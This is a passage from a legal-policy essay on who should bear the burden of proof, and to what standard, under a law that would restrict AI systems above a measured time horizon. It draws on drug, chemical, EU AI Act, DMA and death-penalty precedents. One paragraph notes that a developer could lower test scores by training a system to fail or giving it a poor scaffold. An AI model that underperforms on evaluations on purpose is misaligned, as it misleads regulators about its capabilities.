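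Much of the delay depended on funding. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Typical approval times fell by roughly half over the following decade, while the burden of proof stayed on the sponsor. The EPA had the opposite experience with new chemicals, because Congress gave it many more decisions to make without more money. A precautionary time-horizon law would therefore need a budget for evaluators from the day it took effect.

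The number of trials required has also changed. Congress confirmed in 1997 that the FDA could accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body. From 2005 to 2012, more than a third of the uses that the FDA approved for new drugs rested on a single main trial. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Counting the trials alone, an ineffective drug's chance of passing rises from one in 1,600 to one in 40, though the confirmatory evidence should make up some of the difference. The sponsor still carries the burden of proof. A legislature could likewise make a precautionary rule for AI stricter or looser by changing how many independent test results it requires.

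### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A chemical's toxicity does not change, so a careful study of benzene from 1987 is still valid evidence, although exposure can change, as the argument about protective equipment shows. A model's measured horizon can rise within weeks of a test, after an update or with a better scaffold. A REACH dossier or a drug trial has a large one-time cost but produces evidence that lasts for decades, while a proof that a system is below the threshold might need renewal several times a year. Putting the burden on developers would therefore cost more than an estimate based on the chemical and drug figures. A regulator's proof that a system is above the threshold would go out of date less often, because updates usually lengthen a horizon.

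A time horizon also measures capability, while the older laws mostly concern harm. Neither side in a time-horizon case would need to estimate deaths, compare substitutes or put a price on a life, the issues on which EPA's asbestos rule failed. But the legislature would still have to justify the restriction when it chose the threshold. A badly chosen threshold would restrict harmless systems or clear dangerous ones even if every system were classified correctly. Drug reviewers guard against this kind of error by weighing a drug's benefits to patients against its side effects. Under a law with only an eight-hour threshold, a developer could not avoid restriction by showing that its nine-hour system was useful and safe.

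The drug comparison is weakest on incentives. A drug sponsor has good reason to recruit the right patients and make sure they take the drug, because a careless trial tends to hide the benefit. A developer under the precautionary rule has the opposite incentive, since its case is stronger when its system fails tasks. REACH is the closer parallel, because a chemical company also gains if its tests find nothing. The gaps in the European dossiers suggest how developers' filings might look without thorough checks. Drug regulators face this problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, where sloppy work can make two different drugs look alike. They look for evidence that the trial could have detected a difference if there had been one. An AI regulator could similarly ask a developer to show that its test setup gets good results from a system already known to be capable.

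AI also differs in how fast it changes. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the longest time horizons grow about threefold in 180 days, which most new-chemical reviews exceed, and tenfold in a year. A developer that waited that long for clearance would be selling a system far behind its competitors' latest work, even if it won. When the regulator bears the burden of proof, delay hurts the regulator instead. EPA spent ten years preparing its asbestos rule and lost it two years later. If an AI regulator needed two years to prove that a system was above the threshold, and the trend continued, the longest horizons would by then be about a hundred times as long as when the regulator began.

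## Using a presumption that the developer can rebut

A legislature can set different defaults for different systems. It can choose a test that officials can apply easily, such as whether a model was trained with more than a set amount of computation, and presume that any system that meets this test is above the threshold. The developer may then bring evidence that it is not. For all other systems, the regulator still bears the burden of proof. European Union law contains one such rebuttable presumption for AI models and an older one for large online platforms, which the EU's courts have begun to interpret.

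### What a presumption shifts

Suppose a landlord proves that she mailed a correctly addressed letter to a tenant. Under California's Evidence Code, the court must assume that the letter arrived. If the tenant testifies that it never did, the assumption disappears, and the landlord has to convince the court that it arrived. This presumption shifts only the burden of production. California also presumes that a person who has not been heard from in five years is dead, but that presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, so anyone who claims that the person is alive has to convince the court.

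Whether the presumption shifts the burden of production or the burden of persuasion would decide many time-horizon cases. METR estimated a horizon of about 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with one-sided 95% bounds of roughly 2.1 and 16 hours. Suppose the law sets an eight-hour line and a 95% standard, and Opus 4.5 has the feature that triggers the presumption. Its developer files METR's estimate as evidence that the system is below the line. If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, this filing ends its effect, and the regulator must prove that the horizon exceeds eight hours. The regulator fails because the lower bound is 2.1 hours, and the system goes unrestricted. If the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, the developer must prove that the horizon is eight hours or less. The developer fails because the upper bound is 16 hours, and the law restricts the system.

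A presumption that shifts only the burden of production still gets the developer's results into the record, but the regulator keeps the burden of persuasion for systems in the undetermined band. This is the default in US federal civil trials, where Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence leaves the burden of persuasion with the party that originally had it, unless a federal statute or another of the rules provides otherwise. A drafter who writes only that a system "is presumed to be above the line" may therefore get this weaker presumption by accident.

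### The EU AI Act's compute presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers (usually the developers) of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish directly, so the Act adds a presumption. As the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps.

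The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. With that notification, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Under the article's third paragraph, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, the Commission must reject the arguments if they are not good enough, and the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk.

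The Commission's 2025 guidelines, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), place the burden of rebuttal on the provider. But it isn't entirely clear what the provider has to prove, because Article 52 refers to the absence of systemic risks, whereas the guidelines refer to the presumption of high-impact capabilities. A provider can show a limit on capability with test results, but to show the absence of risk, it would also have to address how people might use the model. A time-horizon law can avoid this ambiguity by making the horizon the only issue.

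Orrick notes that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Arguments submitted with that notification can't include tests of the finished model, so the provider would have to rely on forecasts or results from earlier versions.

The presumption works in one direction only, so a model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations can still be classified. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that the provider can challenge the designation. Six months after a designation, the provider can also ask for a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. The Act offers that reassessment to providers of designated models and does not mention providers whose models were classified through the compute presumption. Those providers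 have reason to want one, since a model can stop matching the most advanced models just because competitors improve.

The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act in 2026, contained no changes to Articles 51 and 52, but anyone copying the articles' wording should still work from the current consolidated text. Outsiders may never learn how well the rebuttal procedure works, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has accepted or rejected.

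### How a similar clause fared in court

Much of Article 52's wording resembles a clause in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. The legal test is qualitative. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway, and hold an entrenched position. Numbers trigger the presumption that a company meets the test:

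- The company has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has met those user numbers in each of the last three years.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did not dispute that it met the numerical thresholds. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. But ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and it argued that its market value came mainly from China and so was a poor guide to its importance in Europe. It also argued that TikTok's users could easily switch, since many already used other social networks. The Commission found these arguments too weak to justify a full investigation and designated ByteDance in September 2023.

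ByteDance sued, and the General Court (2024), the EU court that hears such challenges first, upheld the designation. The company had argued that raising doubts should be enough to get an investigation. The court disagreed, because the DMA requires a company's arguments to "manifestly call into question" the presumption. It interpreted this to mean that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question. The court did not define that phrase as a percentage. The standard applies to getting an investigation, and a company that meets it may still have to prove its case.

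According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Commission had dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, but the court held that it could be relevant. ByteDance still lost on the point because it had not produced evidence that cultural or regulatory barriers kept it from using its worldwide value in Europe. An AI developer could similarly argue, correctly, that training compute is a poor guide to time horizons, and still lose because it offered no test of its own system.

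The General Court also held that a company may use evidence that isn't numerical, as long as it relates directly to the presumption. For one of the three presumptions, the DMA's preamble mentions only one piece of evidence, the number of years for which the service has met the user thresholds. But that number is also what triggers the presumption, so a company limited to it could never rebut the presumption in practice. The court rejected that reading because the law allows rebuttal.

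ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed that it dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026) reports in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and described arguments that meet it as "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also thought the Commission must open an investigation once a company's arguments are that strong, although the DMA provides only that it "may". The opinion covers only parts of the appeal and does not bind the court.

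According to Schrepel, Biondi would also require a company to submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. The AI Act likewise refers to arguments presented "with" the notification. If courts read the AI Act and the DMA the same way, a provider that had to notify the Commission halfway through training could never use its best evidence. The AI Act lacks the DMA's phrase "manifestly call into question", so a court might accept a weaker rebuttal than the DMA requires, but it might not, because Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" its point and describes successful cases as exceptional.

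Cases under the DMA show that companies can rebut a presumption even when the standard is demanding. In 2023, the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without an investigation, and did the same for Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com. After investigations, it also declined to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. Wolters Kluwer reports that every company that reached an investigation won, though the browser maker Opera is challenging the Microsoft decision in court. The Commission had already turned away cases like ByteDance's before that stage, so this record doesn't mean that the investigators were lenient.

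Companies claiming that a service is not an "important gateway" have to argue about what that phrase means. A time-horizon law would replace it with a number of hours and a prescribed test, so a developer would know in advance what result it needed. The dispute would be narrower but not necessarily easier to win, because horizon estimates would still have wide margins of error.

### Who must prove what under recent US texts

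California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These figures are part of a definition rather than a rebuttable presumption, so a developer can dispute how much computation it used but cannot avoid coverage by proving that the model is weak. If the attorney general sues for a penalty, the state would ordinarily have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the model and the developer meet the definition.

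SB 53 has no special rule for who must prove a model's classification, but it does assign the burden of proof in whistleblower suits. An employee who sues over retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence that protected activity contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. California's legislators could have written a similar two-stage rule for classifying models, but they had little need for one because a developer's training records usually establish how much computation it used.

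New York's RAISE Act also started from a compute threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not specify who had to prove that risk or to what standard, so the state would probably have carried the burden in a suit for penalties. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, which removed most of the uncertainty about proof.

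The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would rely much more on judgments about capability. It would ban superintelligent systems and any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and that a system would need only one to be banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

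The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal department had written its rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for that class. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. An inconclusive application would therefore probably fail, which brings the bill close to the precautionary rule for public release.

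In a prosecution, the burden would instead fall on the government. It would have to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, including that the system had one of the listed traits. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Some traits would be harder to prove than others. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which would put today's frontier systems under the ban. A defendant could answer that the models only speed up research that people direct. The bill does not define "recursive self-improvement", and a jury would have to decide how much acceleration is "great".

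*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, extends the definition of superintelligence to systems that someone could "easily" modify to match or exceed human capabilities. The summary does not specify a burden or standard of proof for deciding whether a system meets that test. The same model could fall inside or outside the definition depending on whether its developer must show that modification would be hard or the government must show that it would be easy.

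### A draft clause for a time-horizon law

LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended in comments on California's draft report that legislators use compute thresholds as an "initial filter" and add capability evaluations. A presumption gives each of these a legal effect. The following draft uses an eight-hour line:

1. The agency shall presume that a system is above the line if (a) the training of its model, including the training of any earlier model whose weights it builds on, used more than a stated number of operations, or (b) the system passes at least 13 of the 20 tasks in the agency's screening test.
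2. The presumption places the burden of persuasion on the developer.
3. The developer rebuts the presumption by showing, to the standard of proof in this Act, that the system's 50% time horizon on the prescribed full test is eight hours or less.
4. The developer may file test results after it notifies the agency that a system meets a trigger.
5. The agency shall treat any other system as below the line unless the agency shows, to the same standard, that it is above. The agency may order a full test of any system.
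6. A rebuttal covers the version that the developer tested, with the prescribed tools and computing budget. The presumption returns if the developer materially changes the system.
7. The agency shall compare the triggers each year with the horizons it has measured, and may change the triggers by rule.
8. The presumption does not apply in a criminal case.

Paragraph 2 avoids the default in Rule 301, and paragraph 4 avoids the timing problem in the EU texts. Paragraph 5 corresponds to the Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold. The last paragraph reflects the constitutional rule applied in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), where the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because jurors might have understood a presumption as requiring the defendant to disprove an element of the crime. If a legislature made releasing a system above the threshold punishable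 by prison, prosecutors would have to carry the whole burden of proving that the system was above it.

The screening test in paragraph 1 could use tasks that take a person two hours. If success falls with task length as in METR's formula with a *β* of 1, a system exactly at the eight-hour line would pass 80% of them. With 20 independent tasks and one attempt at each, the chances of meeting the trigger are:

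| True horizon | Expected success rate on two-hour tasks | Chance of passing at least 13 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (twice the line) | 89% | More than 99% |
| 8 hours (at the line) | 80% | 97% |
| 4 hours (half the line) | 67% | 66% |
| 48 minutes (a tenth of the line) | 29% | Less than 0.1% |

One person could complete all 20 tasks in the screening test in about 40 hours. The test can be this small because it only has to identify which developers must take the full test.

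### Which errors the clause reduces

Suppose a market has 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 have time horizons at twice the threshold, 50 at half the threshold and 900 at a tenth of it. At a 95% standard of proof, with errors like those for Opus 4.6, a developer has about a 1% chance of proving that a system at twice the threshold is below it. The chance rises to about 20% for a system at half the threshold and 98% for one at a tenth. A regulator has about a 50% chance of proving that a system at twice the threshold is above it. The table compares the expected results, assuming that errors in the screening test and the full test are unrelated. The compute trigger in the last row is deliberately poor. It flags only 30 of the 50 systems above the threshold, along with 20 of those at half the threshold and 30 of those at a tenth.

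| Rule | Full tests | False restrictions | False clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary rule for all systems | 1,000 | 58 | Fewer than 1 |
| Regulator's-burden rule for all systems | 1,000 | Fewer than 1 | 25 |
| Presumption with the screening test | 84 | 26 | Fewer than 1 |
| Presumption with the poor compute trigger alone | 80, plus any the regulator orders | 17 | 10 to 20 |

Compared with a universal precautionary rule, the screening test more than halves false restrictions and eliminates more than 90% of the full tests. It exempts nearly all weak systems, about 2% of which would otherwise fail the full test by chance, and about 17 of the 50 systems at half the line. The reduction in false restrictions would be smaller if the two tests tended to make the same errors. In the extreme case, all 33 of the half-line systems that met the trigger would fail the full test, because those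 that happened to look weak would already have been exempted.

Most of the remaining errors affect systems somewhat below the threshold. A presumption doesn't make the full test more accurate, so a developer whose system meets the trigger but has a time horizon of half the threshold still has only about a 20% chance of rebutting the presumption. Better tests or a lower standard of proof would help this developer, but a different trigger would help only if it also let through more systems above the threshold.

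### Whether compute is too weak a signal

The usual objection to compute thresholds is that computation is a poor guide to what a system can do. Developers can find more efficient training methods or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. They can also improve a finished model with a better scaffold, which adds nothing to the training total. Conversely, they can waste a great deal of computation on a model that performs poorly.

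These failures matter much less for a presumption than for a fixed definition. If a weak model exceeds the compute trigger, its developer can pay for a full test and, in the example, has a 98% chance of clearing a system whose time horizon is a tenth of the threshold. Under SB 53, the same developer couldn't rebut the classification. A strong model that falls short of the trigger is a bigger problem, because the rebuttal stage doesn't catch it. In the last row of the table, the poor trigger misses 20 strong systems. All 20 go unrestricted if the regulator investigates none of them, and if it tests every one, it can prove its case against about half.

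A trigger also becomes less accurate over time. If an agency sets the number of operations from last year's systems, this year's developers may reach the same horizon with less computation, and more strong systems will fall outside the presumption. Lowering the number catches them but also subjects more weak systems to full tests. The annual review in paragraph 7 is meant to address this, but it requires measured horizons for systems on both sides of the trigger. If the agency tests only systems that exceed the trigger, it won't learn how many strong ones it is missing, so it should also test a random sample of the others.

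The screening test measures capability more directly than training compute does, but a developer could lower its system's score by using a poor scaffold or training the system to fail. Agency staff should therefore run the test themselves and keep the tasks secret. Neither method reduces the compute used in training. The draft clause uses both triggers so that a developer would have to stay below both to avoid the presumption. The compute trigger may catch a large model trained to fail the test, and the screening test may catch a small model that falls under the compute figure but performs well because it was trained on a larger model's outputs.

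Neither trigger helps if the full test cannot measure horizons near the threshold, because then no developer of a very strong system could rebut the presumption. A court that followed the General Court's reasoning in the ByteDance case might object that the presumption had become irrebuttable in practice. The legislature can prevent this by suspending the presumption whenever the agency has no valid full test, but then the strongest systems would go unrestricted unless the regulator could prove its case without one. If the legislature keeps the presumption in force, the clause in effect bans those systems.

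## Choosing how sure the decision-maker must be

The draft clause requires a developer to rebut the presumption "to the standard of proof in this Act", so the legislature still has to choose that standard. A stricter standard for developers produces fewer false clearances and more false restrictions, and a stricter standard for the regulator does the reverse. The right choice depends on how bad each mistake is compared with the other.

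### From the cost of mistakes to a cut-off

In a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process", the law professor John Kaplan treated a verdict as a choice under uncertainty. He argued that judges and jurors should choose the outcome with the best expected result, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*. The same lecture notes include the objection that a juror's job is to find the truth, whatever the consequences. But jurors must give a verdict even when the evidence leaves the truth uncertain, and some wrong verdicts would do more harm than others.

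For a time-horizon line, let *P* be the probability that a system is above the line, *c* the cost of a false restriction and *h* the cost of a false clearance. Restricting the system is a mistake with probability 1 − *P*, so its expected cost is (1 − *P*)*c*. Clearing the system has an expected cost of *Ph*. The decision-maker should restrict the system when restriction has the lower expected cost:

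$$(1-P)\,c < P\,h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

The fraction on the right is the cut-off probability. If a false restriction costs $10 million and a false clearance costs $30 million, the cut-off is 10/40, or 25%.

Statutes usually treat the burden and the standard of proof as separate choices, but together they determine how likely a system must be to exceed the threshold before the law restricts it. If the developer must prove that a system is 95% likely to be below the threshold, the law restricts every system with more than a 5% chance of being above it. If the regulator must prove that a system is 95% likely to be above the threshold, the law restricts only systems with at least a 95% chance of being above it. These percentages are probabilities about a particular system, which a test at 95% confidence does not provide. The table uses 75% for clear and convincing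 evidence.

| Burden and standard | Cut-off probability | Costs that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove "below" at 95% | 5% | A false clearance costs 19 times as much as a false restriction |
| Developer must prove "below" by clear and convincing evidence | 25% | A false clearance costs 3 times as much |
| Either side must prove its case by a preponderance | 50% | The two mistakes cost the same |
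| Regulator must prove "above" by clear and convincing evidence | 75% | A false restriction costs 3 times as much |
| Regulator must prove "above" at 95% | 95% | A false restriction costs 19 times as much |

Under the preponderance standard, who carries the burden matters only if the probability is exactly 50%. Test results rarely produce an exact tie, but a judge may face one when two opposing experts seem equally believable. The "true doubt" rule for coal miners' benefits existed for such cases.

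### The cut-offs applied to Claude Opus 4.6

Suppose a decision-maker reads the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, as a probability distribution. The approximation used earlier for its one-sided bounds gives log-scale standard errors of 0.417 below the estimate and 0.870 above it. With Φ for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value, the probabilities for an eight-hour and a 24-hour line are:

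$$P(H>8) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(12/8)}{0.417}\right) \approx 0.83, \qquad P(H>24) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(24/12)}{0.870}\right) \approx 0.21$$

The next table applies the five cut-offs. Its last two columns assume that other systems have the same relative errors and that the longest horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Cut-off | Opus 4.6 with an 8-hour line | Opus 4.6 with a 24-hour line | Measured horizon at which an 8-hour line restricts | When the best systems reach it, compared with preponderance |
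|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Restricted | Restricted | 1.9 hours | 7 months earlier |
| 25% | Restricted | Not restricted | 4.4 hours | 3 months earlier |
| 50% | Restricted | Not restricted | 8 hours | – |
| 75% | Restricted | Not restricted | 10.6 hours | 1.5 months later |
| 95% | Not restricted | Not restricted | 16 hours | 3.6 months later |

Most of the difference comes from holding each side to a 95% standard. If each side had to meet only a 75% standard, the undetermined band for an eight-hour threshold would run from 4.4 to 10.6 hours instead of from 1.9 to 16. Changing which side bears the burden of proof would then move the date of restriction by about four and a half months instead of 11.

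The probabilities are sensitive to changes in the time-horizon estimate, which depends on the tasks used. Without METR's public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. If the relative errors stayed the same, the probability that the system is above an eight-hour line would fall from 83% to about 45%. It would then be classified as below the line under preponderance and the 75% cut-off, but still as above it under the 25% and 5% cut-offs. With a 24-hour line, an estimate of 13.5 hours instead of 12 would push the probability past 25%.

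Evidence from outside the test suite can also change the probability. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and points to AI agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler. These projects would take people weeks or months, although they came with unusually precise specifications. A decision-maker who has to judge a probability can take such examples into account, unlike one who may look only at the computed interval.

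### Why courts use different standards

If Congress passed a time-horizon law without a standard of proof, a federal agency holding formal hearings would probably have to use preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the use of that standard in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found that Steadman, who managed several mutual funds, had violated antifraud and other rules, and it permanently barred him from associating with investment advisers and investment companies. Steadman argued that such a severe penalty, based partly on circumstantial evidence of his intentions, required clear and convincing evidence.

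By seven votes to two, the Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act already set the standard of proof at preponderance of the evidence. It refused to consider whether a stricter standard would be wiser, because that was a question for Congress. An AI developer who argued that a ban is too severe for an ordinary civil standard would probably get the same answer. But Steadman did not claim that the Constitution required a stricter standard, and the decision covers only hearings that a statute requires an agency to decide on a formal record.

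The decision also shows that the phrase "substantial evidence" can mislead drafters, because the Act uses it for two different standards. When the phrase governs the agency's own decision, the agency must weigh both sides and follow the preponderance, but when it governs a court's review of that decision, the evidence need only be adequate, as in the asbestos case. A time-horizon statute should therefore state the agency's standard directly.

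The leading case on the clear and convincing evidence standard is *Addington v. Texas* (1979), about committing people to psychiatric hospitals against their will. The Court explained, in a passage quoted in Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012), that preponderance is enough in a typical private dispute over money because society has only "a minimal concern with the outcome". It required clear and convincing evidence for commitment because a person's liberty was at stake. It did not require the criminal standard, partly because it doubted that psychiatric diagnosis was certain enough for a state ever to meet it. The Court later required clear and convincing evidence for ending a parent's rights over a child as well.

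A company whose product an agency restricts is more like Steadman than Addington, because it stands to lose revenue rather than liberty. The Constitution therefore probably doesn't entitle it to a standard higher than preponderance of the evidence, though a legislature can set one. The Court's doubt about psychiatric evidence is relevant to choosing a standard of proof for time horizons, because if the available tests can't meet the standard, the party with the burden of proof will always lose.

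In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a federal trial judge in New York published the probabilities that judges of the same court attached to each standard. They ranged from 60% to 75% for clear and convincing evidence, and from 76% to 95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the threshold were eight hours, Opus 4.6's 83% probability would satisfy all of those judges under the clear and convincing standard, but only some of them under the reasonable doubt standard. A statute could avoid this variation by specifying a percentage.

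### Kaplow's objection

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, argues that a standard based on probability alone is usually the wrong kind of rule. He thinks the 50% standard is appealing in large part because 50 is the only obvious number between 0 and 100. A doctor deciding on surgery would consider what the operation would do for a sick patient and to a healthy one, not just whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease.

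Kaplow's deeper criticism is that the usual standards take people's behaviour as given. If a court accepts weaker evidence, it deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones that might look suspicious. He argues that the best standard depends on the size of these two effects. Weak evidence should be enough when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity is at risk, and the law should demand very strong evidence when the reverse is true.

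The accuracy of individual decisions can therefore be a poor guide to how well a law works. If a law deterred every harmful act, any remaining finding of liability would be a mistake. If a time-horizon law persuaded every developer to stay below the threshold, every restriction would be a mistake, even though the law had achieved its purpose. Raising the standard of proof can also increase the number of mistakes, because more people then go ahead with harmless conduct and some of them are wrongly held liable.

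Kaplow makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing drivers, approving drugs or permitting mergers. Here the probability matters directly, though the decision-maker must weigh it together with the harms and benefits. A driving examiner, for example, should be surer that an applicant is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous cargo. Classifying an AI system is mostly a decision of this kind, because it determines what a developer may do with a system that already exists.

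For such decisions, Kaplow's rule leads back to the cost formula. Let *N* be the number of systems on each side of the line and *f* the probability that a system on that side would produce the test result in question. The decision-maker should restrict the system if

$$N_{\text{above}}\; f_{\text{above}}\; h > N_{\text{below}}\; f_{\text{below}}\; c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{f_{\text{above}}}{f_{\text{below}}} > \frac{N_{\text{below}}}{N_{\text{above}}} \times \frac{c}{h}$$

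The ratio on the left of the second inequality is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the test result indicates that the system is above the line. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules can take this form, which makes them easier to compare.

The second inequality also shows that the evidence needed for restriction depends heavily on the group of systems under consideration. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are above the line, so there are 19 below for each one above. Under preponderance, *c* and *h* are equal, and a test result justifies restriction only if a system above the line is more than 19 times as likely to produce it as a system below. If the developer must prove "below" at 95%, *h* is 19 times *c*, and a result is enough if a system above the line is even slightly more likely to produce it than a system below.

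In the earlier example of a market with 1,000 systems, the screening test flags about 84, 50 of which are above the line. A preponderance standard would restrict a flagged system unless its full test results were about one and a half times as likely for a system below the line as for one above it. Kaplow writes that reluctance to use such base rates would be harmful in decisions about future conduct. A statute that sets a probability should therefore also specify which group of systems the decision-maker should use for the base rate.

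A time-horizon law would also affect what developers build, which makes it what Kaplow calls a mixed case. A firm planning a system at half the threshold may abandon it because of the risk of a false restriction, and a firm planning one at twice the threshold may scale it back. A legislature can roughly account for these effects by including abandoned harmless projects in *c* and the value of deterrence in *h*. Kaplow concedes that these quantities are hard to measure and does not recommend a particular standard. Legislators can at least debate whether a false clearance is three times or 19 times as bad as a false restriction.

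The formula leaves out another purpose of a high standard, which is to make it harder for officials to use the legal system against political opponents. Kaplow notes this purpose and says the argument can apply to government civil cases as well as prosecutions. An administration could use a time-horizon law against an AI company it disliked. The precautionary rule would make that easier, because the agency would need no evidence of its own to restrict a system. Having people other than political appointees run the tests and make the decision would reduce the risk under either rule.

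Some lawyers object to this whole approach. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe concluded that people had greatly exaggerated how useful mathematical methods are in court. Tribe also thought these methods conflict too much with other important values for general use, even if they make trials more accurate. The objection is weaker for a time horizon than for an ordinary trial, because most of the evidence already consists of test statistics. It is stronger when experts disagree about whether a developer used a poor scaffold, because no data show how often developers do that.

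### One IQ threshold under several standards

In US death-penalty cases, states apply different standards of proof to nearly the same measured threshold. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities but left the procedures to the states. States generally require a defendant to show significantly low intellectual functioning, usually an IQ of about 70 or below, along with serious difficulties in everyday life and onset before adulthood.

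*An Empirical Assessment of Georgia's Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Standard* (Lucas 2017) counted 33 jurisdictions with the death penalty. Nineteen states required the defendant to prove disability by a preponderance of the evidence, and four required clear and convincing evidence. Two required clear and convincing evidence before trial but only a preponderance at sentencing, and seven jurisdictions had set no standard. Only Georgia required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

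IQ tests commonly have a 95% interval of about five points on either side of the score, or a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the score were the only evidence, a defendant who scored 68 would be 79% likely to have a true IQ below 70. That would meet a preponderance or 75% standard, but a 95% standard would require a score of about 66. Moving from preponderance to 95% thus lowers the score a defendant needs by only about four points. The standard of proof matters far more for time horizons because they are measured much less precisely. With an eight-hour threshold and errors like those for Opus 4.6, the same move would lower the measured horizon a developer needs from eight hours to 1.9.

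Even so, defendants in Georgia almost never succeeded. Georgia was the first state to ban executing people with intellectual disability, after it executed Jerome Bowden, who had an IQ of 59. Lucas found that in the law's nearly 30 years, no jury had found a defendant facing the death penalty for malice murder, the state's main murder charge, to be intellectually disabled. A jury had made that finding for only one capital defendant, in a felony-murder case before *Atkins*.

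Warren Hill's case shows that the standard of proof can determine the outcome. A state court found that Hill had proved his disability by a preponderance of the evidence but not beyond a reasonable doubt. He met the higher standard for intellectual functioning but not for everyday skills. The state's three experts later changed their minds and agreed that he was disabled, but Georgia executed him in January 2015.

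By the cost formula, a 95% burden on the defendant would make sense only if wrongly sparing someone were 19 times as bad as wrongly executing someone. Georgia's legislators probably didn't intend that. According to testimony that Lucas cites, they meant the criminal standard to apply to guilt, but the drafter added disability to the end of the same sentence. Drafters of a time-horizon statute could make a similar mistake if they used one sentence to set the standard for both a system's classification and its developer's misconduct.

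Lucas's figures don't show how many defendants were actually disabled, and they cover only jury verdicts, so they leave out anyone who avoided a death sentence through a plea. Defendants also faced an obstacle besides the standard, because jurors had to decide on disability at the same time as guilt. When Hill challenged the standard, a federal appeals court noted that the record contained no data on how often the standard led to errors. An AI agency could avoid that gap by publishing how many developers try to rebut the presumption and how many succeed.

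Georgia changed both features in 2025. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) reports that the reform passed the House 172 to 0 and the Senate 53 to 1. Under the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 123* (2025), the defendant has the burdens of production and persuasion, but need only prove disability by a preponderance of the evidence. A judge may decide the issue before trial, and must hold a hearing if both sides ask for one. A defendant who loses can raise it again before the jury, which now considers disability only after deciding guilt.

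### What courts did about measurement error

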